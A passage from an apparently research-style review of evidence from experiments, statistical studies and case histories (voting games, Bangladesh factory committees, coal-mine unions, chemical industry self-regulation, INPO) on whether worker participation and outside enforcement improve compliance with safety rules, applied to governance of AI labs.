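People also learn from a vote that others in their group want to cooperate, which could explain the effect without any special respect for democratic decisions. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues ran more sessions with 148 students in 2009. The computer usually imposed the fine, but students also learned whether at least two people in their group had voted for it. Supporters of the fine who learned that it had this support cooperated 62.5% of the time, well below 82%. The researchers concluded that this information accounted for only about a fifth of the effect.

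Dal Bó and colleagues also split the fine's supporters by their scores on a mathematics test. In the lower-scoring half, 86% cooperated when the fine was chosen by vote and 38% when it was imposed. In the higher-scoring half, 77% and 76% did. Dal Bó and colleagues see this as evidence against the information explanation, because they would expect higher-scoring students to learn more from a vote. The smallest of these four groups had 16 students, so the pattern could be chance. If the pattern is real, a vote may do little to make engineers more compliant, since they would probably score well on such a test.

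### Electing the person who punishes

The computer in this game imposed the fine automatically, so nobody had to catch anyone. In *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) studied enforcement by a person, working with farmers in Uganda who already belonged to the same cooperatives. The sample was 1,543 farmers in 50 cooperatives, according to *Legitimate authority?* on the research site F1000.

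The farmers played a public goods game, in which each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot, usually doubling it, and shares it among everyone. The group earns most if everyone gives everything, but each player earns most by giving nothing. In some groups the farmers elected a monitor with the power to punish, and in others the researchers picked one at random. The farmers responded more to the authority of an elected monitor.

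*The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* (Grossman and Baldassarri, 2012) found that farmers who deferred to authority in the game also tended to cooperate more outside it, in their own organisation. Washington Monthly's *How politics can make people cooperate* (2013) reports that members cooperated more when they saw their organisation's leaders as more legitimate. The second finding is only a correlation, and members may well think highly of their leaders because the organisation already works.

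The lottery is a convenient comparison but a slightly odd one for AI labs, where the alternative to an elected inspector would be an appointed expert. An election also changes who gets the job, so farmers may have listened to a respected neighbour they would have followed anyway. The comparison with a lottery can't easily rule that out.

Other experiments suggest that many people can authorise enforcement while only a few carry it out. In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) let players give their power to punish to someone else. Groups in which everyone kept that power failed to stop free riding. Groups could sustain cooperation when cooperative members who were reluctant to punish gave their power to members willing to use it. On this evidence, a small enforcement body is not a problem in itself if the people it protects gave it its power. At an AI lab, however,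 that power usually comes from the chief executive.

How enforcers are paid may also matter. According to the review article *Punishment*, an experiment in Liberia found that punishment by leaders increased cooperation only when the leaders received a flat fee, and not when they profited from punishing. This result is in some tension with the case for rewards in the theoretical literature. The official in Törbel who kept half of each fine had a good reason to look for breaches, but villagers might have suspected him of looking too hard. A flat fee from a common fund, which Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for supervisors inside AI labs, would avoid that suspicion.

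### Weak penalties and groups that reject good rules

Fines on AI labs may be small compared with what a lab earns from an early release, so it matters whether people obey a rule when breaking it is still profitable. Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld tested this in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* (2006), again with a public goods game. A mild penalty did not produce compliance when the experimenters imposed it, but compliance improved a lot when groups voted for it. Voting for the penalty led people to expect others to contribute, and people tended to obey when they expected this.

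Tyran and Feld's result is open to an objection that Dal Bó and colleagues raise against earlier experiments in general. Groups that pass a penalty may contain more cooperative people than groups that don't, even if the experimenter formed the groups at random.

Kamei (2016), in *Democracy and resilient pro-social behavioral change*, tested whether voting on a rule affects people's behavior beyond that rule. Each participant belonged to two groups at once, with different partners in each. People whose group had voted in a weak penalty contributed more there, and Kamei cautiously suggests that the experience may also have made them contribute more under a penalty they had no say in. Kamei gives the example of students who vote for a smoking ban at their school and then respect the ban at the public library too. A lab's staff might similarly take a regulator's rules more seriously after writing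 some of their own.

Carlo Gallier found a less favourable result in *Democracy and compliance in public goods games* (2020). He tested a rule that required full contributions and was backed by a weak penalty. Groups that voted for the rule contributed more, but democratic choice had no direct effect once he accounted for who chose the rule and what the vote revealed.

Gallier therefore disagrees with Dal Bó and colleagues about how voting works, though their games differ enough that both could be right. The practical consequence is fairly modest. If a vote works mainly by showing people that their colleagues support a rule, a lab could get part of the benefit by polling its staff and publishing the result, but if the act of deciding matters, the poll would have to be binding.

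*The Hard Problem of Cooperation* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2012) reports the most worrying result for AI labs. Eriksson and Strimling first observed how people behaved in a public goods game, then sorted them into cooperative and uncooperative groups. The groups played under rules with monitoring, rewards and punishments modelled on Ostrom's principles. When the rules were fixed and the punishments were high, both types of group generally made the large contributions the rules required. When the groups could vote to change the rules, the uncooperative ones failed to reach high cooperation.

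This result counts against letting only the people who gain from a breach choose the rules. Each competing AI lab has something to gain from skipping a safety test that its rivals perform, even if the people who run it are cooperative. An industry body in which the labs vote on their own penalties could therefore end up with weak ones.

Even ordinary students often rejected a useful rule. In the Brown experiment, 129 of the 276 voted against the fine, and 20 of the 38 groups whose votes counted ended up without it. Over the next ten rounds, those 20 groups cooperated about 12% of the time, against 65% in the 18 groups that chose the fine. The average across all 38 groups was 37%, compared with 33% in groups where the computer imposed the fine. In the first round after the vote, however, cooperation was 43% in the groups that decided for themselves and 50% under the imposed fine. Letting people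 choose therefore did about as well as imposing a good rule on everyone, because the extra cooperation in groups that passed the rule roughly made up for the low cooperation in groups that rejected it.

### Direct votes in Indonesian villages

Students in a laboratory know that the game ends within the hour, but Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, randomly varied how 49 Indonesian villages made real decisions. The villages were applying to a national government programme, financed by a World Bank loan, for money to build things like roads and irrigation channels. Each village proposed one general project and one project chosen by women.

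In 32 villages, representatives made both choices at meetings, as the programme normally required. About 48 people, out of an average population of 2,200, attended a typical meeting. Most were officials, neighbourhood heads or representatives of village groups. In the other 17 villages, every adult could vote directly, and an average of 807 people, or 79% of those eligible, did so. Both groups of villages drew up the list of options in the same way, through small local meetings.

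The direct vote made people happier with the result. The share of villagers who said the chosen project matched their wishes rose by 21 percentage points, and satisfaction with the whole programme rose by 13 points. Approval of the village head and of Indonesia's president did not change, so these gains did not simply reflect a better opinion of government in general.

The decisions themselves changed much less. Direct votes did not change the type of general project villages chose. They moved women's projects to poorer parts of the village, but also brought the type of project closer to what village leaders preferred. Olken suspects that richer women still dominated the local meetings that drew up the options in poor areas. Letting more people vote does not help much if a small group chooses the options, and the same could happen at an AI lab that let the public choose among three policies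 drafted by its executives.

Olken's results are good evidence about stated acceptance but much weaker evidence about behaviour. In villages with a direct vote, 84% of respondents planned to give free labour to the project, compared with 70% elsewhere. Slightly fewer planned to give money. These answers were not binding, and the study ended before construction began, so nobody knows how many people actually gave their labour.

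### Safety committees in garment factories

A trial in Bangladesh is the closest experimental test of whether participation improves safety. After the Rana Plaza factory collapse killed 1,134 people in 2013, the government required every factory with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. Factory owners resisted because they saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, reports that by mid-2017 only 210 of the 1,549 factories under government oversight had formed a committee.

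For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau worked with the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a group of 29 international retailers and clothing brands. She randomly assigned 41 of their supplier factories to a programme that enforced the law and 43 to wait for it. All but one of the factories already had a committee on paper, but only 15% of the committees had ever carried out a risk assessment.

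In the 41 factories, the Alliance trained two workers and two managers from each committee for two days. It then approved a plan of required activities and checked for six months, by email, phone and site visits, that the committee was carrying it out. A factory that repeatedly failed to send evidence risked suspension by all 29 buyers. The threat was credible because the Alliance suspended 179 factories in its five and a half years.

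When Boudreau's team returned, the programme had been running for three to four months in most of these factories, and 56% of their committees had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15% in the waiting group. The programme raised her overall index of compliance by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much factories normally differ) and her index of physical safety and awareness by about 0.16. Visits to factory clinics fell by 15 to 16%, although this figure covers only 62 factories and is on the edge of statistical significance. Wages, employment and productivity did not fall.

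The gains were mostly in cheap safety measures, such as machine guards and protective equipment. The committees did not speed up the repairs that earlier building inspections had called for, many of which required large investments. Boudreau points out that pressure for such spending might need more time to work, and that a quarter of the factories had already finished at least 90% of their repairs. Still, the trial is not evidence that participation makes companies follow expensive rules.

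Workers also reported lower job satisfaction, even though their factories had become safer. This is the reverse of the Indonesian pattern, where people were more satisfied but the researcher observed no change in behaviour. By the last visit, four to five months later, the estimated effect on satisfaction had turned positive, though it was statistically significant only in better-managed factories. Compliance with the committee law remained higher, but the lead in physical safety was no longer statistically significant.

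Factories with stronger management practices accounted for most of the improvement in compliance and safety. Those with weaker practices did not improve, and their workers were the ones who became less satisfied. Boudreau concludes that outside enforcement and a company's competence probably work best together.

The trial also illustrates how hard it is to detect breaches from a company's own records. Of the 36 factories that had taken part in the programme by the second visit, 13 had committees that had not carried out a risk assessment, according to the research team. The Alliance's records showed that all 13 had. The team found that a couple of these factories had falsified the record, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. One factory in the waiting group listed workers as committee members, although all the real members were managers.

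Both groups of factories had committees on paper, so the trial compares participation that a powerful outsider enforced with participation that hardly anyone enforced. It can't separate the workers' contribution to the improvement from the effect of the buyers' attention. Boudreau found longer and more practical meeting minutes, and signs that workers reported more safety problems, so the committees probably helped by passing information to managers. The committees could investigate accidents and recommend improvements, but employers still decided whether to spend money. The buyers had power over employers because they could take their orders elsewhere.

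### Fair procedures and welcome results

Villagers in Olken's experiment became more satisfied even where the type of project stayed the same, and the effect held after he controlled for how well each project matched their preferences. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues are more sceptical in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019). They ran many experiments, some with invented decisions and some with real ones. Fair procedures made people somewhat more willing to accept a decision, but whether they liked the decision mattered far more. Esaiasson and colleagues conclude that governments can gain little acceptance by changing their procedures.

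The two findings are compatible, since a procedure can have a real effect but a much smaller one than winning or losing. For AI labs, this suggests that consultation will have the most effect on people who would have been fairly content anyway. A fair hearing may not do much to change the mind of an executive who loses a profitable launch because of a safety rule.

Acceptance is also only a step towards compliance. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017) that research on procedural justice had not shown that fair treatment causes people to obey the law. Surveys do find that people who regard the police as fair also say that they obey the law. Someone who already trusts authority, however, may both judge an officer kindly and keep to the speed limit. Tyler defended the theory the same year in a reply with the title *Procedural Justice and Policing: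 A Rush to Judgment?*

A later trial supports each side in part. David Weisburd and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned police officers in three American cities to an intensive course on procedural justice or to no such course, and sent them to 120 places with a lot of crime. Reported crime fell by 14% where the trained officers worked, relative to the other places. Residents there were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force, but they did not rate the police as significantly more legitimate. Better treatment may therefore reduce crime, while the step that the theory relies on, a stronger belief in the authority's legitimacy, did not show up. (The trial tested how officers treat people, which is different from giving people a vote.)

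### From volunteers to AI labs

Almost all the participants in the voting games voted on rules that would bind them. The closest equivalent at an AI lab is a vote among the engineers and managers who have to run the safety tests. A rule chosen by the public is imposed on the lab, like the fine that the computer imposed at Brown.

Imposed rules can still work well. The imposed fine raised cooperation at Brown from 15% to 50%, but the computer applied it to every offender. A public vote on AI safety would need an enforcer nearly as reliable, and the vote would not create one. The vote could make a government more willing to fund an enforcer, but none of these experiments tested that.

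The stakes in the laboratory were tiny. In the groups that chose the fine, a student whose partners cooperated 72% of the time gave up about 7 points (14 cents) per round by cooperating. It is encouraging that so many did so, but this is weak evidence of how a launch team would act if cooperating meant giving up billions of dollars. The factories in Bangladesh had more at stake, and the committees there did not speed up the most expensive repairs during the first few months.

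An average level of compliance can also be too low for safety. Suppose a rule protects the public only if ten people all follow it, and each decides independently. If each complies 58% of the time, as supporters of the imposed fine did, all ten comply in only 0.4% of cases. At 82%, the rate for supporters of a fine their group had chosen, all ten comply in about 14% of cases, so the rule still usually fails. A lab that relied on buy-in alone would need far higher compliance than any of these votes produced, or a second check to catch what the first person skips.

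The experiments therefore support giving a lab's own staff a say in the safety rules they have to follow, mainly as a supplement to enforcement by someone else. Labs could test this more directly at modest cost. Boudreau could run her trial because the Alliance was introducing its programmes in stages anyway. Similarly, a lab that introduced a new testing procedure team by team could let randomly chosen teams help write the checklist and give the other teams the finished text. Someone outside the teams, with access to the computers as well as the paperwork, could then count the steps each team skipped.

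## Statistical studies of safety rules in other industries

Statistical studies can follow thousands of firms for many years, but nobody chose at random which firms would involve more people. Workers may form a union because their mine is dangerous, and a company may join a safety programme because its record is bad. Researchers therefore have to estimate how much of any difference between firms existed before some of them involved more people.

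### Union safety committees in coal mines

Some of the strongest evidence on worker participation comes from underground coal mines in the United States. *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) compared 355 mines that had a union at some point between 1993 and 2010 with about 2,300 that never had one.

The United Mine Workers of America, the dominant union, runs safety committees at individual mines. The committees carry out their own inspections, accompany government inspectors and track companies' appeals. In extreme cases, a contract with an association of coal companies lets them shut down a dangerous section of the mine. Non-union mines come under the same federal safety law, so the comparison between union and non-union mines mainly concerns who detects breaches and who can stop work, and much less who wrote the rules.

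Morantz adjusted for factors such as each mine's size, age, productivity, location and recent penalties. The table gives her main estimates for injuries per hour worked.

| Type of injury | Union mines compared with similar non-union mines |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 65% lower |
| Traumatic injuries, such as fractures, burns and amputations (including deaths) | 24% lower |
| All reported injuries | 15% higher |
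| Non-traumatic injuries, such as those from repeated movements | 35% higher |

The estimate for deaths is imprecise, with a plausible range from 29% to 83%, because only 353 miners in the sample died.

In the table, union miners seem to get hurt more often but die less often. Morantz attributes this discrepancy to differences in how union and non-union mines report injuries. A company can hardly hide a death or an amputation, but it can much more easily leave strain from repeated movements out of its records, and non-union miners may not report injuries for fear of reprisals. Some unions may also encourage exaggerated claims. If reporting is the cause, the union mines' advantage should be largest for deaths and shrink as injuries become easier to hide or dispute, and the table shows this pattern.

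Comparing AI labs by the number of incidents they report would have the same problem. A lab where employees can speak freely could report more incidents than a secretive one and still be safer.

Morantz can't rule out that union mines were safer for some other reason. Most researchers think dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, in which case her figures understate the benefit of unions. But careless operators may be especially good at keeping unions out, which would have the opposite effect. She had no data on the age, experience or pay of the miners at each mine. National surveys suggest union miners are older, but the age gap did not grow along with the safety gap. Other researchers can't easily check her work, because the agency that supplied the union records did not let her share them.

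The data include 164 mines that gained or lost a union, so the same mine can be compared with and without one. Deaths were about 62% lower in the union years, but traumatic injuries were only 10% lower, a difference that is not statistically significant. Morantz gives these results little weight because more than half of these mines went through a major disruption, such as a long closure or a change of owner, at around the same time. That is reasonable, but it leaves the result for traumatic injuries without the most valuable confirmation.

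The benefit also depended on the size of the mine and the period. Among the largest quarter of mines, traumatic injuries were 30% lower at union mines, while the smaller half showed no clear reduction. Small mines may struggle to keep a committee active. From 1993 to 1998, traumatic injuries were only 8% lower at union mines, a difference that could be due to chance, but after that they were more than 30% lower. Studies of the 1970s had found no benefit. Morantz thinks the most likely reason for the delay is that the union needed years to train members who could use their rights. If she is right, giving an AI lab's employees the power to inspect and object might achieve little until some of them had learned to use it.

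Government inspections probably don't explain all of the union's benefit. Inspectors spend more time at union mines, but that difference is smallest at large mines, where the benefit was greatest. Every mine in the study faced inspectors who could impose fines, so nobody can tell from these data what the committees would have achieved without that threat.

### Worker representatives in other workplaces

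The coal result is unusual. Morantz's review covers studies of construction, manufacturing, forest product mills and public employees in New Jersey, and most of them found no significant reduction in accidents where workers had a union. Better reporting at unionised workplaces could be hiding a benefit in these industries too.

Research on worker representation in company decisions has also found modest effects. In 1991 Finland gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. Jarkko Harju, Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer compared firms affected by the law with others in *Voice at Work* (2021). Productivity rose slightly, while job quality, including workers' health, improved a little at most. In *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer found that the effects on workers and firms in several countries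 were mostly zero or small and positive.

These studies did not measure whether firms followed safety rules, so they bear only indirectly on the enforcement claim. The representatives in Finland mainly gained information and a chance to speak. Union miners could stop the work, and this deeper participation may be why they had a larger effect. But mining is also much more dangerous than most jobs, so a safety committee had more harm to prevent.

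### Self-regulation in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt.

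*Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) lists involving the community in decisions among the programme's aims. An American campaign group tested the programme's openness in 1992 by calling 192 participating plants and asking nine questions about their policies. About 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question, or roughly one in ten of the plants called.

Chemical executives kept control of all four stages. They sat on the association's board, and each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The pollution code required continuing reductions but did not specify their size. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member for persistent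 violations but had never done so.

King and Lenox tested whether this was enough to change how companies behaved. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 American chemical plants had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Companies that joined the programme were dirtier than average for their line of business, perhaps because they had the most to gain from its reputation.

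After the programme began, the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by less than 2. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar plants, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. They therefore concluded that members had not improved faster than non-members, but were more cautious about saying that the programme had made members worse.

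Members may simply have reported their emissions more honestly, as King and Lenox acknowledge. Morantz faced the same difficulty with minor injuries. More honest reporting would explain why members looked dirtier at the start, but it would explain their slow improvement only if their reporting also became more complete over time or they had fewer easy cuts left.

The programme did better at protecting the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to other firms after a major crisis in the industry, and less harm once the industry had set up the programme. Together with the emissions data, this suggests that companies got some of the benefit of self-regulation without the effort. Unlike the villagers on Ostrom's shared pastures, a chemical company that pollutes loses mainly its reputation, and changing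 public opinion may cost it less than changing its plants.

### Why pollution and accidents gave different answers

A company that expects to have trouble cutting pollution may join the programme for help, and would then improve slowly whether or not it joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001.

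Their method uses what economists call an instrument, something that makes a company more likely to join but has no other effect on the plant under study. If regulators in New Jersey force a company to clean up its plant there, joining Responsible Care costs the company less, because it already has to make some of the promised cuts. The order should not directly change pollution at the company's plant in Louisiana, so if pollution there changes too, membership is the likely cause.

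With this correction the programme looked worse. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, enough to offset about four years of reductions at the average plant's rate of about 4% a year.

This method could mislead because a company under pressure in New Jersey might move its dirtiest production to Louisiana, which would raise pollution there even if Responsible Care had no effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used instruments that are less open to this objection, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. The exact size of the effect is still uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft with a smaller sample, found no average effect in most of its calculations and a 7 to 9% increase in pollution in several. Neither version provides evidence that members cut pollution more than other firms.

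In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), found the opposite for accidents. They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented about three of these accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%.

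This figure depends heavily on the correction for which companies join. In the raw data, members' plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. The model in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, puts members' accident rate without the programme at 4.31, almost four times the rate at non-members' plants. Members may well run more hazardous plants, but that is a large gap to accept based on a model. The result is also significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers normally use. When the economists instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the main estimate.

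If both results are roughly right, they probably differ because preventing accidents cost companies less than cutting pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that preventing accidents saves a company money on insurance and legal claims, and mostly requires attention from managers. The programme encouraged that attention, because chief executives had to sign annual reports and leaders of the better companies put pressure on the worse ones at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often required new equipment and brought little profit, since the law did not limit several of the chemicals.

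The factories Boudreau studied in Bangladesh followed a similar pattern, adopting cheap safety measures but making expensive repairs no faster. A pact among AI labs might therefore work fairly well at getting them to protect their models from theft, which they already want to do. It would be much less reliable at getting them to run a test that delays a profitable release.

The reduction in accidents may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, used a similar method for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme mainly helped its early members, or that other companies caught up.

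### Outside certification

From 2005, the association required every member to have an independent auditor certify its management practices. Outsiders began helping to detect breaches, but the industry still wrote the rules. The change is a rare chance to study the effect of opening detection to outsiders while the other stages stay largely the same.

Li and colleagues used data on 1,460 plants to compare the change in accidents after 2005 at members' plants with the change at non-members' plants, which did not need the certificate. Certification had no statistically significant effect, whether they counted all serious accidents, only fatal ones or only those related to the programme's codes. Li and colleagues think that companies were already following the accident rules out of self-interest, so auditors had little left to correct.

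They also report some evidence that members reduced pollution more than non-members after certification began. If so, outside checks helped with the promise that members had been neglecting and made no difference to the one they were already keeping. This fits the enforcement claim well, but the work on pollution was preliminary. The association also changed its management system in the same period, so the audits may not explain the whole improvement.

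Academics, like auditors, can check on an industry from outside. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because American law forced chemical plants to publish their emissions, and they warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited their research with directly helping the programme improve. If so, two academics with public data helped improve the programme when the community's promised involvement had not. Outsiders have no comparable record of AI labs' safety performance, measured each year in the same units.

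### Pressure from regulators

King and Lenox suspect that sanctions imposed by "informed outsiders" may be necessary. They contrast Responsible Care with self-regulation in the nuclear power industry, which had a powerful government agency behind it. King's later list of what successful programmes share also starts with coercion, either from campaign groups or from the threat of regulation, followed by impartial evaluation and forums where members can discuss and revise the rules. Participation in this list is mainly a way of keeping the rules up to date.

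Government inspections seem to reduce accidents even without any change in who writes the rules. *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance* (1989) covers 6,842 American factories between 1979 and 1985 and estimates that 10% more inspections with penalties would reduce accidents by 2%. The effect is modest, so an agency would need many more inspectors to reduce accidents substantially. Inspectors also tend to visit places with bad records, where accidents often fall back to normal by themselves, so it is hard to know how much of the drop inspections cause.

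*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examined how regulatory pressure affects voluntary promises. It used data on American industrial sites that were subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to find and report their own violations. Sites were more likely to keep this promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

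The finding about threats suggests that sanctions aren't the only reason companies improve. Companies that volunteer may already care about the result, while those that make a promise under threat may mainly want to end the regulator's scrutiny. But the volunteers might have improved anyway, and statistical adjustment can only partly remove that difference. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

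The result on competitors is especially relevant to AI labs, where executives often worry about falling behind. A lab that spends an extra month on a safety test loses less if an inspector also makes sure that its rivals do the test. Consultation inside a single lab, however broad, would not assure it that its rivals are doing so.

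## Case histories from nuclear power, garment factories and genetic engineering

Case histories can show who stopped a dangerous activity on a particular day, or who gave in when stopping it became expensive, which statistics on thousands of plants rarely show. However, there are only a few case histories, and each has its peculiarities. Garment manufacturing, nuclear power and genetic engineering are useful cases because the people in charge of safety differed or changed while the hazard stayed much the same.

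### The Accord and the Alliance in Bangladesh

Large cracks appeared in the Rana Plaza building the day before it collapsed in April 2013, but managers ordered people back to work. None of the factories inside had a union. Phil Robertson of Human Rights Watch argued that workers with more of a voice might have been able to resist the order.

Western clothing companies responded with two safety programmes. Brands, retailers and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety on 15 May, three weeks after the collapse. The Daily Star calls it a legally binding five-year agreement. A group of mainly North American companies stayed out and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety that summer. According to the LSE, both programmes had independent inspectors check all of their members' Bangladeshi suppliers, and both enforced the resulting repair plans. The programmes differed mainly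 in who oversaw the inspectors.

Unions shared the Accord's steering committee with the companies, under a chair from the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. They could take a company that broke its promises to arbitration, and courts in the company's home country could enforce the award. No union signed the Alliance, whose members made their commitments to each other. Donaghey and Reinecke, in *When Industrial Democracy meets Corporate Social Responsibility*, treat the Accord as an example of industrial democracy, in which the people affected by rules help make them and carry them out. They place the Alliance in the tradition of corporate social responsibility, which tends to treat workers as passive recipients.

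The contrast is less sharp than these labels suggest. The Alliance gave some outsiders seats on its board, and *Multi-stakeholder initiatives in Bangladesh after Rana Plaza* (2019) classes both programmes as multi-stakeholder initiatives. The table compares them around the end of 2018, when the Alliance closed. The programmes reported their own repair rates, and the factory figures are approximate.

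| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Governing body | Companies and unions, with a neutral chair | Companies and some outsiders, no union signatories |
| Companies | More than 200 | 29 |
| Factories covered | About 1,600 | About 700, after suspensions |
| Faults repaired | About 90% | 93% |
| Suppliers ejected | Roughly 100 | 179 |
| Arbitration cases brought by unions | 2 | None (unions had no such right) |

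On these figures, the company-run Alliance did at least as well as the Accord. It ejected about one supplier in five, compared with about one in 16 under the Accord. The Alliance could have been stricter, but its members could also have found it easier to replace suppliers or given them less help with repairs. Ejection also doesn't make a building safer, since the owner can look for less demanding customers.

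The repair rates are also less impressive than they look. In a graduate thesis written as the Accord's first term was ending, Hepburn found good progress on fire and electrical faults, but about half of the structural problems were still unsolved, and many of those repairs were more than two years late. A repair rate counts every fault equally, so a factory that replaced 95 bad cables and left five cracked columns unrepaired would score 95%, even though the columns could bring the building down. The Alliance's rate also covers only the factories that remained in the programme. If the 179 factories it ejected had repaired half of their faults, and every factory had started with the same number of faults, the combined rate would be about 84%.

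The programmes differed most in what could happen to the brands. In 2016 the two global union federations that had signed the Accord brought arbitration claims against two brands, accusing them of not doing enough to get their suppliers' factories repaired. One brand settled in December 2017. The other settled in January 2018, paying $2 million for safety improvements in its suppliers' factories and $300,000 to a union fund for workers. The settlements kept secret the brands' names and how much the first brand paid. Other buyers therefore learned that breaking a promise could be expensive, but not which promises the two companies had broken.

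In their model of tripartism, Ayres and Braithwaite called for this kind of outsider, who can prosecute when others won't. Nobody outside the Alliance could have brought such a claim against one of its members. The Alliance could punish a factory owner in Dhaka, but only other retailers could judge an American retailer that paid a supplier too little to cover repairs.

Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, credits the Accord with sweeping change in building safety. He gives four reasons: worker representatives had real power, buyers were responsible for the effects of their purchasing, they had to leave unsafe suppliers, and the agreement was legally binding. He is probably right about the package as a whole, but the four features came together, so we can't tell from this case how much the unions' seats contributed. Companies could in principle have signed a binding contract with an insurer rather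 than with unions.

Other problems further weaken the comparison. Companies chose which programme to join, and American firms were less likely to choose the Accord, so the two programmes' members differed in their customers and their fear of lawsuits. Several hundred factories supplied members of both programmes, so it is hard to tell which programme led to their repairs. Boudreau also found, in a trial of safety committees, that the Alliance's own records were unreliable in at least one respect.

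A third group of about 1,500 exporting factories had no buyer in either programme and came under a government scheme instead. By 2018 they had made well under half of their repairs. These factories were often smaller and poorer, so the difference isn't all due to enforcement. Still, the difference suggests that buyers' power to withdraw orders, which both programmes had, mattered more than whether unions sat on the committee.

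The Accord was also narrower than its supporters sometimes imply. Factory owners had no seat, though they had to pay for most of the repairs, and neither did the Bangladeshi government. Both came to resent the Accord, and after a long court case a new council of owners, brands and unions took over its local work in 2020. This fits the buy-in claim, since the groups left out were the ones that resisted. But admitting the owners gave them a share in running the inspections of their own factories, which is a risk for enforcement.

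Worker participation inside the factories also depended on the government. Anner counts 228 new unions registered between mid-2013 and the end of 2014. Officials then began rejecting many more applications.

### The nuclear operators' club

American nuclear companies chose a much narrower arrangement. In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and told the industry to also police its own standards of excellence. Two months later the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Chief executives of the companies it inspects sit on its board. An advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry reviews its work but can only advise.

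The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described its inspections. A team usually has about 20 members. One third are permanent INPO inspectors, another third are on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they also watch the operators deal with simulated emergencies. Writing and reviewing the report takes up to two more weeks. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years.

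The main advantage of such a narrow system is expertise. INPO matches industry salaries, which a government agency usually can't do, and the visiting inspectors run similar equipment themselves, so they can notice more in two weeks than most outsiders could. In the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO reports a budget of about $110 million and expects its members to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in a year.

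INPO grades each site from 1 (the best) to 5, which means problems serious enough for a shutdown. By 2011 it hadn't given a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and reveals all the grades. An executive whose site got a 4 has to explain it to the others on the spot. At the dinner for all the conference guests, INPO congratulates only the sites with a 1, about 40% of the total. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes an executive on INPO's standing among his peers: "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

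Low grades also cost companies money, because their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sees the grades and charges safer sites less. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and none has ever tried. In its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), INPO said it had never needed to suspend a member, and that suspension would limit a company's ability to get insurance.

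The blogger Devanney thinks another financial link explains why the companies founded INPO. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires all reactor owners to contribute if an accident at any plant in the country causes more damage than that plant's own liability insurance covers. He argues that Three Mile Island made the owners realise they were in effect insuring each other. This makes INPO's members more like the villagers on Ostrom's shared pastures than the chemical companies in Responsible Care.

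INPO was weaker at the start. According to Wallace's slides on the industry's experience, some members challenged it in its first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more authority. Its reputation for toughness dates largely from its dealings with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, scheduled more inspections and met the owner, Philadelphia Electric, but did not get a satisfactory response.

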